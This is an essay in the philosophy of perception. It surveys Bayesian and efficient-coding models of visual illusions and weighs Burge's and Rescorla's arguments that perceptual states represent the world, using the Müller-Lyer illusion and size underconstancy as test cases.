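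*Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010) followed up by testing what drives the learning. Eleven people trained by touch, as before, and the change was still there several days later. Another 11 also saw the disks in stereo throughout training, so they saw the right shape from the start, and they learned much less. Ten more trained without touch. They judged each disk from its shading before seeing it in stereo, and learned about as much as the touch group. Learning thus seems to depend on finding out that a first impression was wrong. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the judgements. In it, people choose "convex" or "concave" at random, each with its posterior probability, rather than using a loss function to pick a single best answer.

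The slow-speed prior can change too. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which people judged the direction of moving lines on five consecutive days. They all began with the usual illusion, in which faint lines seem to move at right angles to their length more often than they do. The illusion faded and then reversed in a group trained with lines moving at 8 degrees per second, but it did not change in a control group trained at 4 degrees per second.

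In both cases, the same image came to look different after new experience, in the direction expected if a prior had changed. This supports the idea that something in the visual system plays the role of a prior, but it leaves open whether priors are actual mental states, as Rescorla thinks. The visual system also doesn't seem to use a single prior for every task. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that training by sight and touch shifted the light direction people assumed when they judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disk among others.

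### Biases away from the prior

In the examples so far, the prior pulls the estimate towards what is common, but some biases go the other way. In many experiments, people see a line tilted slightly from the vertical as more tilted than it is. A simple Bayesian model predicts that the line will look closer to vertical, because natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones. Similarly, *Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* notes that the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. The same reasoning predicts that the larger one will feel heavier, because large objects are usually heavier than small ones.

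*Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* (Wei and Stocker, 2012) proposes an explanation for the bias in tilt. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, the brain has limited resources and devotes more of them to the values it meets most often. Suppose the visual system divides the range of tilts into steps, each covering an equal share of the tilts a person encounters. The steps will be narrow near the vertical, where tilts are common, and wider further away. Three neighbouring steps might stand for tilts of 8, 10 and 13 degrees.

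Suppose noise in the neurons is equally likely to leave a measurement unchanged, move it one step up, or move it one step down. A measurement of 10 degrees could then have come from a tilt of 8, 10 or 13 degrees. Since the three steps cover equal shares of the prior, each tilt has a posterior probability of one third. The posterior mean is (8 + 10 + 13) / 3, or about 10.3 degrees, which is farther from the vertical than the measurement.

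The prior pulls the estimate towards the vertical, because tilts there are more common per degree. But the coding is coarser on the side away from the vertical, so the likelihood extends further that way and pulls the posterior mean with it. Wei and Stocker showed that this outward pull is the stronger of the two when the noise is internal and the prior falls steadily over the range of tilts the measurement could have come from. With low noise, the bias is roughly proportional to the slope of 1/p², where p is the prior. The result also depends on their use of squared error as the loss. If the loss were the size of the error instead, the best estimate would be the posterior median, which is 10 in this example, and the bias would disappear.

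If the noise is instead in the stimulus itself, as when a pattern's elements have various tilts, the uncertainty spreads equally far, in degrees, on both sides of the average. This strengthens the pull of the prior but not the outward pull, so the bias away from the vertical should shrink as the pattern becomes noisier. Wei and Stocker found this in published data. They also predicted that the response curves of tilt-sensitive neurons would be lopsided. Their model neurons averaged 1.24 on an index of asymmetry, compared with 1.26 in earlier recordings from cats. *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) extended the account to spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern of stripes.

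Critics had already complained that Bayesian modellers choose whatever prior and likelihood suit their data, and a theory that allows biases in both directions may seem able to fit any result. Wei and Stocker answer that efficient coding removes much of this freedom, because the frequency of each tilt in the environment determines both the prior and the likelihood. Mathematics also limits the estimates of an observer whose prior is correct. *Repulsion from the Prior (2017)* gives a short proof that posterior means cannot vary more than the true values do. In the speed example with the smaller noise, the true speeds' variance of 16 is the sum of the estimates' variance, 12.8, and the remaining uncertainty, 3.2. Such an observer's estimates also cannot be too high, on average, for every true value.

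Later studies have given efficient coding mixed support. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources (2024)* uses it to explain why surrounding stripes change the apparent tilt of the stripes in the middle. But *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system (2023)* offers another reason why experiments on tilt have found biases in both directions. It reports a small bias away from vertical for tilts very close to vertical, and a bias towards vertical over a much wider range of tilts around those. It suggests that noise may hide the smaller effect.

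Wei and Stocker's claim that the environment determines the prior and the coding together seems harder to defend when people have only just learned which values are common. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation (2025)* examined judgements of probability in an experiment where two ranges of values came up especially often. People's estimates moved towards both ranges. A model whose coding matched the new prior predicted that estimates would move away from them, while a model that let the prior and the coding differ fitted the data. This suggests that a prior can adapt to new conditions before the coding does.

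Newly learned priors do not always pull perception towards what people have learned to expect. Seriès and Seitz report an experiment they ran with Chalk, in which faint dots moved in two directions more often than in others. Within minutes, people saw the motion as closer to those two directions than it was, and sometimes saw dots moving that way on a blank screen. In *Serial dependence does not build up to central tendency bias*, by contrast, people judged tilts from a limited range, and their judgements were biased away from the middle of the range, although the researchers had expected a bias towards it. *Motion direction biases around the clock* describes a session in which dots moved up and to the left more often than in any other direction. When people answered wrongly, they avoided that direction, and their answers clustered around rightward motion rather than the opposite direction.

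## How does the argument from vision science to representation run?

Burge and Rescorla both argue that because theories like these explain perception well, we should believe that perceptual states represent the world. Their arguments have the same form:

1. Vision science successfully explains what people see, including constancies and illusions.
2. Its explanations classify perceptual states by their accuracy conditions.
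3. Without accuracy conditions, the science would explain less.
4. We should believe in whatever a successful science cannot do without.
5. Therefore, perceptual states really have accuracy conditions, which means that they represent.

People believe in electrons for much the same reason. Nobody has seen one, but physicists can explain far more with electrons than without them. Burge and Rescorla differ mainly in how they support the second and third premises.

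### Burge's version

Burge (2010) briefly states the argument in *Origins of Perception*, the lecture that Barcellos translated. He first sets aside the word "representation", which scientists also apply to states that merely register things. A biologist could even describe an organism's DNA as representing the body that develops from it, but as with the planet's orbit, the explanation would lose nothing without this description.

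Burge thinks the psychology of vision is different, because its main aim is to explain how people perceive particular things and their attributes, and when they suffer illusions. Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, works through one of Burge's examples, the reverse of the grey paper with the painted shadow. The visual system treats a fuzzy edge, a difference in depth across an edge, or an intensity ratio above 10 to 1 as a sign that the lighting has changed and not the surface.

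A spotlight with a very sharp edge, shining on a flat, plain pavement, may give none of these signs. The viewer then sees a patch of paler material, as if someone had painted one there.

In both cases the same process produces the same type of state, which is accurate for the paint and inaccurate for the spotlight. The explanation covers both because sharp edges usually do come from changes in the surface. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, stress that an assumption of this kind has to explain failures as well as successes. Without accuracy conditions, a psychologist could still say which pattern of light caused which state, but not that the viewer was right about the paint and wrong about the spotlight. Burge thinks vision scientists set out to explain this difference.

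Burge calls the rules that govern such processes "formation principles". According to Adams and Maher, he regards them as regularities in how the visual system transforms its input, and denies that the viewer or the visual system reasons from them. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the Bayesian idea that vision is a kind of inference.

Burge uses constancies to determine which sensory systems represent. When a sheet of paper moves into the shade, a visual system with lightness constancy separates the effect of the light from that of the surface. The resulting state concerns the paper rather than the stimulation of the eye. Burge calls this objectification, and holds that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has constancies. Many senses fail this test. Schwarz reports in *Review of Tyler Burge* that Burge classes smell and taste as largely non-perceptual, along with sensations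 of heat, cold and pain. Burge says the same of the visual states that guide a honey bee in fast flight along a route.

### Accuracy and survival

Burge distinguishes biological function, which a system fulfils when it contributes to survival and reproduction, from representational function, which a system fulfils when its states are accurate.

The overactive predator detector was useful despite its inaccuracy because false alarms gave the animal exercise. An inaccurate system can also be more useful than an accurate one because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that 100 shadows pass over each of two voles, and that hawks cast five of them. The first vole's visual system reacts at once and represents every shadow as a hawk's. It is wrong 95 times, but the vole always escapes. The second vole's system takes longer and is right 99 times, but it mistakes one hawk for a cloud, and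 the vole dies. The first system is much less accurate, yet natural selection will favour it unless 95 needless dashes for cover do more harm than a death. Adams and Maher note that fast, inaccurate systems often help an animal more than slow, accurate ones.

Burge credits the philosopher Kathleen Akins with prompting some of his thinking here. She argued that the human sense of temperature is a poor thermometer. A good thermometer shows a small change when the temperature rises slightly, but receptors in the skin may exaggerate a change that matters to the body. She called such senses "narcissistic" because they register how the world affects the animal rather than how the world is.

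The separation of accuracy from usefulness supports the third premise. If accuracy were just a kind of usefulness, a scientist could replace every mention of it with correlations and biological functions and lose nothing. Burge therefore needs accuracy to be a standard of its own. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he even says that biological success could, in principle, go with inaccuracy at every level.

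The review *Tyler Burge, Origins of Objectivity* (*Crítica*, 2012) finds a gap in this reasoning. On Dretske's theory, a state that helps an animal to flee can acquire two functions, to cause the flight and to indicate the predator. The first vole's state causes flight perfectly but fails 95 times to indicate a predator. So an indicator can also fail while the animal thrives. If such failures show that representing is not a biological function, they show that indicating isn't one either. But Burge thinks that states which merely register things can have the function of indicating them, and that biology explains such states completely.

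This objection seems right. The vole example shows that accuracy and survival are different standards, but not that the standard of accuracy applies only to perceptual states. The review still accepts that perception differs in kind from other sensing, because perceptual systems have formation principles that go beyond the stimulation to its causes in the environment. Burge's argument therefore depends mostly on formation principles and constancies.

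### Rescorla's version

Rescorla starts from particular Bayesian models and looks at how scientists describe both what is being explained and what explains it. His main example is from dead reckoning, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as someone might do when crossing a dark room. People who use it to reach a target often go too far.

An older theory attributes the error to a leak in the running total of distance travelled. Suppose someone moves at 2 metres per second towards a target 20 metres away and measures this speed correctly, but loses 2 per cent of the running total every second. The total will reach 20 metres after about 11.2 seconds, when the person has gone 22.3 metres.

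Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people underestimate their speed because they have a prior that favours slow speeds, and that the total doesn't leak. If a person moving at 2 metres per second estimates 1.6, the total will take 12.5 seconds to reach 20 metres, and by then the person will have gone 25.

The two theories predict different results when people have worse evidence of their speed. In a virtual-reality experiment, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues varied how densely visible elements covered the ground. These elements stream past as a person moves, so a sparse covering gives a less reliable measure of speed. In the Bayesian model, the prior then has more influence. If it lowered the estimate to 1.25 metres per second, the person would go 32 metres. The leak, by contrast, should be the same however sparse the elements are. People overshot more with sparse elements,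 as the Bayesian model predicted.

The model also explains why people stop short of very distant targets. They become less sure of their position as they travel, and beyond a certain distance the stopping point with the highest expected reward comes before the target.

Rescorla points out that this explanation refers to representation throughout. Saying that someone overshot implies that the person had a goal and missed it. The model explains the miss by an estimate of distance that was too low, and therefore inaccurate. It explains the estimate by a prior that gives high probability to slow speeds, and a hypothesis about speed is correct or incorrect depending on how fast the person is moving.

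The mathematics alone doesn't specify what the prior concerns. The prior appears in the model as a downward-sloping curve, which could equally describe a prior favouring small sizes or short distances. The modellers say in words that it concerns speed. Rescorla argues that without mentioning what the prior concerns, we could not say which prior it was, and so could not use it to explain anything. This would be true even if we described only where people stopped, without mentioning a target.

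The same analysis applies to the ridges that Ernst and Banks asked people to judge, where the prior and the posterior assign probabilities to possible heights. Rescorla leaves open what these possibilities are. They might be possible worlds, the heights themselves or mental symbols for heights, but he argues that the states would represent heights on any of these readings.

The experiment on dead reckoning is good evidence for a prior, but it is not a test of representation. The older theory also gives the traveller a running total of distance, and a leak makes this total too low. Someone could therefore reject the prior and still believe in inaccurate estimates. To defend the third premise, Rescorla relies on a broader claim about the history of psychology, which is that theories without representation have consistently failed to explain as much. He gives the example of James Gibson's theory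 of direct perception, which he says cannot explain many constancies and illusions. (Supporters of rival accounts of illusion disagree.)

### Springle's charge against Rescorla

Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, argues that Rescorla's version leaves out the central part of Burge's argument. According to Burge, scientists need accuracy conditions only where a sensory system has the function of representing. We therefore need evidence that vision has this function, and the success of Bayesian models doesn't provide it, because the modellers assume that vision's job is to recover the properties of the environment. Springle adds that researchers in active vision, who assume that vision's job is to guide action, have had successes too.

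Rescorla has a partial answer. He agrees that a Bayesian description proves nothing by itself, since one could "explain" why a lectern stays still by saying that it wants to be in the best place in the universe and believes it is already there. That explanation adds nothing to the physics, whereas the models of motion and dead reckoning unify many results and predict new ones. He can also say that his case doesn't depend on what vision is for. If a state assigns a probability to the hypothesis that one is moving between 1 and 2 metres per second, that hypothesis is true or false whether the system's function is to describe the world or to reach a target.

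But this answer assumes that the state is about speed and not merely correlated with it. Springle's charge is strongest here. Rescorla shows that modellers identify their states by sizes and speeds, and that their models work. He says much less about what makes a state inside the person represent a size or a speed. Burge at least offers constancies as evidence that such states do represent these properties. Springle doubts that evidence too, partly because people's judgements of size and shape often fall short of full constancy. Springle prefers to think of perceptual states as appropriate or inappropriate for action.

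Schwarz has the opposite complaint, that Burge's book does not discuss Bayesian models. These models use a notion of content that is more than correlation but does not require constancies. On its own terms, Rescorla's version could therefore extend to senses that Burge excludes. If scientists had a successful Bayesian model of how people judge temperature by touch, Rescorla would have the same reason to say that touch represents temperature as he has for dead reckoning and speed. Burge would first want to know whether touch has constancies.

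### Success and classification

The first premise is the safest, although vision science's success is uneven. Ganson and colleagues note that no theory yet explains everything about how light or dark surfaces look. Some critics complain that Bayesian models explain little because they don't explain where priors come from. Rescorla replies that this leaves the models incomplete but still explanatory. Similarly, Darwin explained a great deal by natural selection without knowing how heredity worked. The argument needs only some successful explanations, and the work on cue combination and motion illusions seems to provide them.

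The second premise needs more care. Suppose a person looks at a white mug, and someone swaps it for an identical one while the person blinks. The person's state before the blink is accurate only if the first mug is white, and the state after the blink is accurate only if the second mug is white. The accuracy conditions differ, but a psychologist would class the two states as the same type, since the eye receives the same light and the visual system processes it in the same way. Burge agrees with this classification. The *Tyler Burge, Origins of Objectivity* review objects that it is then hard to see how a state's content can both fix its accuracy condition and determine its type.

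Burge responds by distinguishing a general element, such as the attribution of whiteness, from its application to a particular thing on a particular occasion. The two states share the general element. The reviewers wanted him to explain this distinction further, but some version of it seems necessary. Rescorla allows for it by counting any property that contributes to an accuracy condition as representational. On this reading, the second premise is that vision science classifies states by the sizes, colours and shapes they attribute to things. This is easier to defend than the claim that it classifies them by their complete accuracy conditions.

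A further difficulty, as Ganson and colleagues explain, is that philosophers such as John McDowell can accept that the visual system contains representations but deny that a person's perceptions are representations. On this view, the inner states only enable the person to perceive. Burge replies that psychologists take themselves to be explaining perception itself, and that they test their theories against what people report seeing.

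### The line between perception and sensation

The third premise is the hardest to defend. It depends on a distinction between perceptual states, whose explanation requires accuracy conditions, and other sensory states, whose explanation doesn't. Burge uses constancies to distinguish the two, but several critics argue that constancies can't support this distinction.

Ganson and colleagues argue that Burge leaves out too much by using constancies as his criterion for perceptual representation. Stereo vision depends on assumptions about the world, as Marr showed, but its mechanism is not in itself a constancy mechanism. Burge says it gives us "distance constancy", because a red circle, a blue square and a rough black object can all look equally far away despite stimulating the eyes differently. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't recognise a constancy of this kind. A sheet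 of paper still looks white after someone cuts it into a new shape, but no one calls this lightness constancy, because the new shape doesn't make the paper's colour harder to see. If every kind of stability counts as a constancy, Burge's criterion no longer comes from the science.

Adams and Maher argue that constancies also fail to establish representation. A constancy mechanism still produces a response that goes with a cause, so if simpler responses of this sort don't represent, it is unclear why these should. Suppose we replaced the thermometer that read too high in the morning sun with one that measured the sunlight, subtracted its heating effect and showed the true air temperature however hot the bulb became. The new thermometer would have a constancy for air temperature, and an unusual lamp could fool it. Yet it seems no more capable than the first one of being wrong by a standard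 of its own. Burge could reply that the thermometer's standard of correctness comes from the people who built it, while an animal's doesn't come from anyone else. But then the constancy would not explain why the animal represents and the thermometer doesn't.

Lauren Olin argues that Burge has not established a distinction between perception and "mere" sensation, partly because some constancies may depend on unchanging features of the stimulation. Suppose two papers reflect 80 and 40 per cent of the light. Under 100 units of light, they send 80 and 40 units to the eye, and under 50 units they send 40 and 20. The ratio stays at 2 to 1. Olin cites work by Foster and Nascimento showing that similar ratios between the responses of cone cells in the retina could in principle support colour constancy, at least for the relations between colours. A system that registered the ratio would respond in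 the same way under both lights. By Burge's own standard, this looks like registration of the proximal stimulus, and the explanation seems to need no accuracy conditions.

Ratios alone can't explain the particular shades people see, though, because papers that reflect 40 and 20 per cent of the light also have a ratio of 2 to 1. The psychologist Alan Gilchrist proposed that the visual system treats the surface that sends the most light to the eye as white. In a scene with only these two papers, this rule would make the 40 per cent paper look white, which is an illusion. The explanation of this illusion seems to go beyond the stimulus, as Burge says it must.

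But Gilchrist's rule still takes a pattern of light and produces a state. Calling the result an illusion assumes that the state represents white surfaces, and not just whichever surface sends the most light. Altschul defends Burge by arguing that a perceptual system's states represent the particular features of the environment that shaped its principles over its history. Burge applied the same view to cracks and shadows, so anyone who shares Segal's doubts about that case will have doubts here.

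Olin's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a constancy is always enough for perception. It is weaker against the claim that some visual states represent, since Burge can point to explanations, like those of the spotlight and the grey paper, in which it seems to matter whether the visual state is right or wrong. But the objection does make it less clear where Burge's line between perception and mere sensing falls, as the disputes over smell and temperature show. Schwarz asks whether our sense of temperature sometimes misrepresents how hot a thing is. A metal railing and a wooden bench that have stood outside all night are equally cold, but the railing feels colder. One can call this an illusion about the railing, or say that the skin correctly registers how fast it is losing heat. Schwarz objects that Burge settles such cases by stipulation, and that he also dismisses biologists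 who attribute content to the bee's visual states.

### From indispensable to real

The fourth premise is a form of scientific realism, the view that when a theory explains well, we have reason to think it is at least approximately true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejects this view for science in general. He thinks we can use a theory to make predictions without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. Rescorla observes that few of those who doubt the reality of Bayesian states reject realism about all of science. Most believe in electrons, so they need a reason to treat psychology differently.

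But realists need not believe every detail of a successful theory. Taken literally, the slow-speed model has the traveller assign a probability to each of uncountably many ranges of speeds. Rescorla accepts that a finite approximation may be closer to the truth. A realist must therefore decide which parts of a model to believe, and the natural choice is the explanatory parts. Egan thinks that the computation is the explanatory part and that the content is a gloss on it, so she can accept the fourth premise and reject the third.

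## Does explaining an illusion require a state that is wrong about the world?

Burge relies heavily on illusions such as the spotlit pavement, and his argument seems easy to generalise. An illusion is by definition a perceptual state that presents something as it is not. Vision scientists explain illusions, so they explain inaccurate states, and only a state with an accuracy condition can be inaccurate.

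Philosophers often explain illusions by appealing to a state that is wrong about the world. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, quotes Michael Tye, who thinks the simplest explanation of an illusion is that the experience has a content and the content is false. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, adds that we must appeal to inaccurate perceptions to explain why actions fail, as when someone misjudges the height of a step and stumbles. Like Burge, Hill thinks a theory that mentions only the information a state carries cannot account for such errors.

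The definition alone, however, doesn't show that explaining an illusion requires an inaccurate state. Astronomers explain sunrises by the earth's rotation, and using the word "sunrise" doesn't commit them to a sun that rises. Vision scientists might likewise explain what happens when people look at so-called illusions without supposing that any perceptual state is wrong. We can find out by comparing explanations of a single illusion that include an inaccurate state with explanations that don't.

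### The Müller-Lyer lines

Franz Müller-Lyer published the best-known example in 1889. Two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends, which spread outwards on one line and fold back over the other like arrowheads. The line with the outward fins looks longer. In a variant, the viewer tries to mark the middle of a single line with fins at its ends and centre. On the web page *Müller-Lyer Illusion*, the vision scientist Michael Bach estimates his own error at about 10 per cent.

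Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh (2008), in *Processing of the Müller-Lyer illusion by a Grey parrot*, found the effect in a parrot named Alex too. Alex could name the colour of the bigger or smaller of two objects and said "none" if they were the same size. The researchers showed him figures whose central lines had different colours. In 32 of 50 tests, his answers agreed with the illusion that people see.

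An explanation should account for why the error goes in a consistent direction, why its size varies by degrees with the shape of the fins, and why the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Some philosophers have inferred from this persistence that learning the truth cannot affect what we experience. Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, objects that the knowledge might affect the experience without removing the illusion. That seems right, but the persistence does show that the illusion is not simply a belief that the lines are unequal.

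### A false judgement

Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, would place any mistake about the lines in our judgement of them, not in the experience. *Perceptual Integration and Visual Illusions* similarly places illusions of visual space in cognition rather than perception. Either view can explain why someone new to the illusion misjudges the lengths. But a person who has measured the lines no longer misjudges them, and one still looks longer. We also need to know why almost everyone is inclined to make the same mistake.

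Bill Brewer answers both points in *Perception and its objects* (2007). He argues that we should characterise an experience by the physical object the person sees, together with the viewpoint and conditions, rather than by a content. An object can then look a certain way because it resembles standard examples of things that are that way. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure resemble a longer line farther away and a shorter line nearer the viewer. This resemblance makes it understandable that someone would take the lines to be unequal, whether or not anyone does. It also determines which line looks longer, and it remains after the viewer has measured them.

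Brewer's choice of resemblance is close to the psychologist Richard Gregory's theory that the fins act as misleading cues to depth, like the edges that meet at the corner of a room. The evidence for that theory is weak. Phillips points out that the illusion gets stronger at extreme fin angles that people rarely see in real corners. The version with outward fins gets weaker once the fins are longer than half the line, although people can see corners of that shape by looking up at a ceiling. DeLucia and Hochberg also found much the same illusion with three-dimensional objects that people could view freely, where there should be little doubt about depth.

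In *Perception and Its Objects, by Bill Brewer*, a review of Brewer's later book, Byrne (2021) doubts that appealing to some other resemblance would help. A straight stick half under water sends the eye the kind of light that a bent stick would send in air, so we can specify that resemblance by optics alone. The Müller-Lyer lines resemble unequal lines only in their effects further along in the visual system. Brewer could say which effects matter only by picking out those that occur when lines look unequal, which assumes what he set out to explain.

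One of Brewer's objections to the idea that the experience has a false content is that there is no principled way to say how the world would have to be for the experience to be correct. He asks whether one line is supposed to look too long or the other too short, and by how much. Byrne replies that psychologists answer this routinely by putting a plain line beside a finned one and adjusting it until the two look equal. If a 9-centimetre plain line matches a 10-centimetre line with inward fins, then the finned line looks 9 centimetres long. Brewer's opponents can therefore describe the graded size of the illusion more easily than Brewer can, since he has to find a resemblance that varies in degree to match it.

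Brewer's other objection is harder to answer. The lines look unequal, but all four ends seem to be where they are. If the ends of each line are 10 centimetres apart, the lines can't differ in length, so no possible scene would make the whole experience correct. Brewer finds this unattractive, but an inconsistent experience would still be inaccurate, and there are other apparent cases. After someone has watched a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without getting any higher. If the visual system estimates motion and position separately, or length and position separately, the estimates may not agree.

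Travis disagrees with vision science less than he appears to. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, explains that Travis is attacking the idea that conscious experience has a "face value", which the person can recognise and then accept or reject. Travis allows that brain states may represent, and even misrepresent, as long as they don't represent anything to the person. Burge doesn't think that perceivers must be able to recognise the contents of their perceptual states. Travis could therefore accept an explanation in which some state of the visual system is wrong about the lines, and deny only that the person's experience is wrong.

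### The report and the ruler

An experimenter can define an illusion without mentioning inner states, as a mismatch between what people report and what a ruler measures. This definition captures the direction and size of the Müller-Lyer effect exactly. It also captures the effect's persistence, since people who know the lines' true lengths still make the same settings when asked to match how the lines look. But the definition only describes these facts and does not explain why they occur.

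It also fails to distinguish illusions from other biases. Phillips describes an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which people saw three dots, one above another, and said whether the middle dot was to the left or right. People naturally judge this against an imaginary straight line. When they deliberately adopted a different standard, their answers shifted, but they remained just as good at telling one offset from another. Their reports no longer matched the ruler measurements, although there is no reason to think the dots looked any different.

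Signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling such judgements, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose people see single lines of 5 or 7 centimetres and call each one "short" or "long". Because of noise, a line's effect on the visual system varies around its true length, say with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If people say "long" whenever the effect exceeds 6 centimetres, they will say it to 16 per cent of the shorter lines and 84 per cent of the longer ones. Now suppose that adding outward fins raises these figures to 34 and 95 per cent. Exactly the same percentages would result whether the fins added 0.6 centimetres to the effect of every line or left the effects alone and lowered the standard for "long" from 6 to 5.4 centimetres.

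Experiments on the Müller-Lyer lines have found this pattern, in which fins shift people's answers without making them worse at telling lengths apart. Most researchers choose the first explanation because they take the second to be about decisions, and the illusion is plainly perceptual. Phillips thinks they have overlooked the possibility that the fins might change the standard people naturally apply, without any decision on their part. People would then see the lines' actual lengths, but in a different way.

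This would explain why the illusion persists, since a person can't just drop a natural standard. It doesn't explain why outward fins should lower the standard, or why they should lower it by this much. Phillips replies that those who believe in misrepresentation also have to ask vision scientists why the visual system misrepresents the lines. He is right that both accounts need an explanation from vision science, so the choice between them depends on what the processing turns out to be.

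### Processing described without content

The mathematician Alain Goriely, in a lecture for Gresham College (2025), models many geometrical illusions as small deformations. Nearby lines and circles act somewhat like forces that bend or displace the main line or circle. Goriely describes these interactions with simple laws, which he can also derive from simplified models of the visual system. The laws can specify the direction and size of a deformation. They also make sense of why an illusion persists when the viewer knows about it, since the interactions are between parts of the figure and don't depend on what the viewer knows.

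If we read the laws only as describing how a pattern changes, they do not imply an error. A fairground mirror stretches the image of a face without being mistaken about the face. To treat the deformation as a misperception, we have to add that the deformed state is about the length of the line on the page. Tye and Hill would add this. In an earlier paper, Morgan and colleagues suggest doing without it. They call "illusion" a "value judgement" that the experimenter makes because people have not measured quite what they were meant to measure.

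They propose that the visual system can't measure a line separately from its fins, and that people respond partly to the distance between the centres of the two pairs of fins. Suppose each line is 10 centimetres long, with 2-centimetre fins at 45 degrees to it. The centre of each pair is then about 0.7 centimetres beyond the end of the line if the fins point outward, and about 0.7 centimetres short of the end if they point inward. The distances between the centres are about 11.4 and 8.6 centimetres, so someone who responded to them would call the line with outward fins longer, and would be right about the distances.

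Theories of this kind predict that the illusion will change with attention, and Phillips lists several studies in which it did. In 1923 Bates found a smaller illusion in people who tried to ignore the fins than in those who attended to the total impression. Mundy had people spend five minutes reading out either large letters or the small letters that made them up. Afterwards, the illusion was stronger than usual for those who had read the large letters and weaker for those who had read the small ones. Both results fit the idea that people respond to the figure as a whole, and Phillips concludes that at least some illusions may involve no misrepresentation. On this view, people see a real feature of the figure, its overall extent, and that feature guides their answers about the line.

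But the same results also fit R. H. Day's theory, in which the visual system combines cues from the line and from the whole figure into a single, incorrect estimate of the line's length. Illusions Index, an online catalogue, lists this "conflicting cues" theory among the most discussed explanations. The two theories can match on every measurement the visual system takes and every answer the person gives, and still differ on whether there is an error, because they differ on which property the state represents.

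### Which property is the percept about?

Byrne's matching method can't show whether the illusion involves an error, because a plain line's length is the same as its overall extent. If someone matches a 10-centimetre line with outward fins to an 11-centimetre plain line, they may be wrongly seeing the finned line as 11 centimetres long, or rightly seeing its overall extent as 11 centimetres.

The same uncertainty affects ordinary judgements of size. According to Springle, V. R. Carlson reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that the results depended on what the experimenter had asked. Under "projective" instructions, people try to match the size of the image an object casts. Under "apparent" instructions they judge how big it looks, and under "objective" instructions they judge how big they believe it is. If a 1-metre post stands 10 metres away and an adjustable post stands 2 metres away,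 the near post must be 20 centimetres tall to cast an image of the same size. People given projective instructions set it close to that height. With objective instructions they set it to about 1 metre or somewhat more, and with apparent instructions they often set it a little short, at perhaps 80 centimetres. Psychologists call this shortfall underconstancy, and many experiments have found it even when people had plenty of cues to distance.

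Gary Hatfield thinks underconstancy should not surprise us. If size constancy were complete, the walls of a long corridor would not seem to converge at all, but they do. He proposes that all of visual space contracts with distance. In an experiment Franz Hillebrand published in 1902, people who arranged black cords on a white table to look parallel set them farther apart at the far end. If the far end of the table looks only 80 per cent as wide as it is, the gap there has to be 1.25 times the near gap to look the same. Walter Blumenfeld ran a similar experiment with small lights in a dark room, where there were fewer cues to distance, and the rows that looked parallel spread apart even more with distance.

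Whether it is correct to see the distant post as matching an 80-centimetre one depends on what is being estimated. Eighty centimetres is 20 per cent too small as an estimate of the post's physical size, and four times too large as an estimate of the size that would cast the same image. It could be exactly right as an estimate of the post's size in contracted visual space, but if that only means the size the post appears to have, no one could ever get it wrong, and the state would have no meaningful accuracy condition.

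Springle's doubts about Burge's use of constancies rest partly on these findings. The findings are evidence against the view that vision usually delivers exact sizes, but much weaker evidence against the view that the states are about physical size. An estimate can be roughly accurate, and 80 centimetres is far closer to the post's height than to the size of its image. However, participants give different answers under apparent and objective instructions, and a theorist who treats one of those answers as the content of perception needs a reason for choosing it.

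### Is "illusion" a useful category?

If slight underconstancy makes a percept inaccurate, most distant objects give us illusions. Brian Rogers thinks any cutoff here would be arbitrary. In *When is an illusion not an illusion?* (2022), he argues that the word "illusion" has no coherent definition. It is usually defined as a mismatch between what we perceive and reality, but a percept can be compared with many different aspects of reality. The colour a person sees seldom corresponds to the wavelengths that reach the eye, yet nobody calls that an illusion, because the colour usually corresponds to what the surface reflects.

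Rogers adds that nobody counts some mismatches between the world and what we see as illusions. People fail to see a very dim spot of light, and they see a mixture of red and green light as yellow. Scientists understand both effects and regard them as part of how vision works. Rogers suspects that we reserve "illusion" for effects we can't yet explain, such as the Müller-Lyer lines. He also thinks that line drawings of this sort leave out the information vision normally uses.

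One of Rogers's main examples is the Ames room, whose far wall slants so that one corner is much farther away than the other. Through a peephole, it sends the eye the same pattern of light as a rectangular room, and people see it as rectangular. Rogers says this is not an illusion, because no seeing machine could distinguish the two rooms from the peephole.

That argument confuses making the best use of the evidence with being accurate. The viewer at the peephole may make the best use of the evidence but is still wrong, because the wall slants. Likewise, the Bayesian estimate of the grey paper with the painted shadow was the best available but wrong.

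The standards can differ widely. Phillips imagines paying people 50 cents for each short line they classify correctly and 1 cent for each long one. With equal numbers of 5- and 7-centimetre lines and the same noise as before, the most profitable policy is to say "long" only when the effect exceeds about 8 centimetres. This policy earns an average of 25 cents a line, compared with 21 for a cutoff of 6 centimetres, but it misclassifies 83 per cent of the long lines. The standards are still not wholly independent, because the payments depend on which answers are correct, just as the squared-error loss in Bayesian models depends on the true value. Calling an estimate optimal in this sense therefore already involves comparing estimates with the world.

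Rogers still treats percepts as accurate or inaccurate. He describes an experiment by Irvin Rock in which people moved their heads from side to side while looking with one eye at nine glowing discs in a dark room. Many did not see that the discs were at three different distances. Rogers calls this a perceptual failure due to poor information rather than an illusion. He also holds that the constancies evolved to let us perceive sizes and surfaces more or less correctly. He objects to dividing percepts into illusions and non-illusions, but a scientist could accept that objection and still explain why some percepts are wrong.

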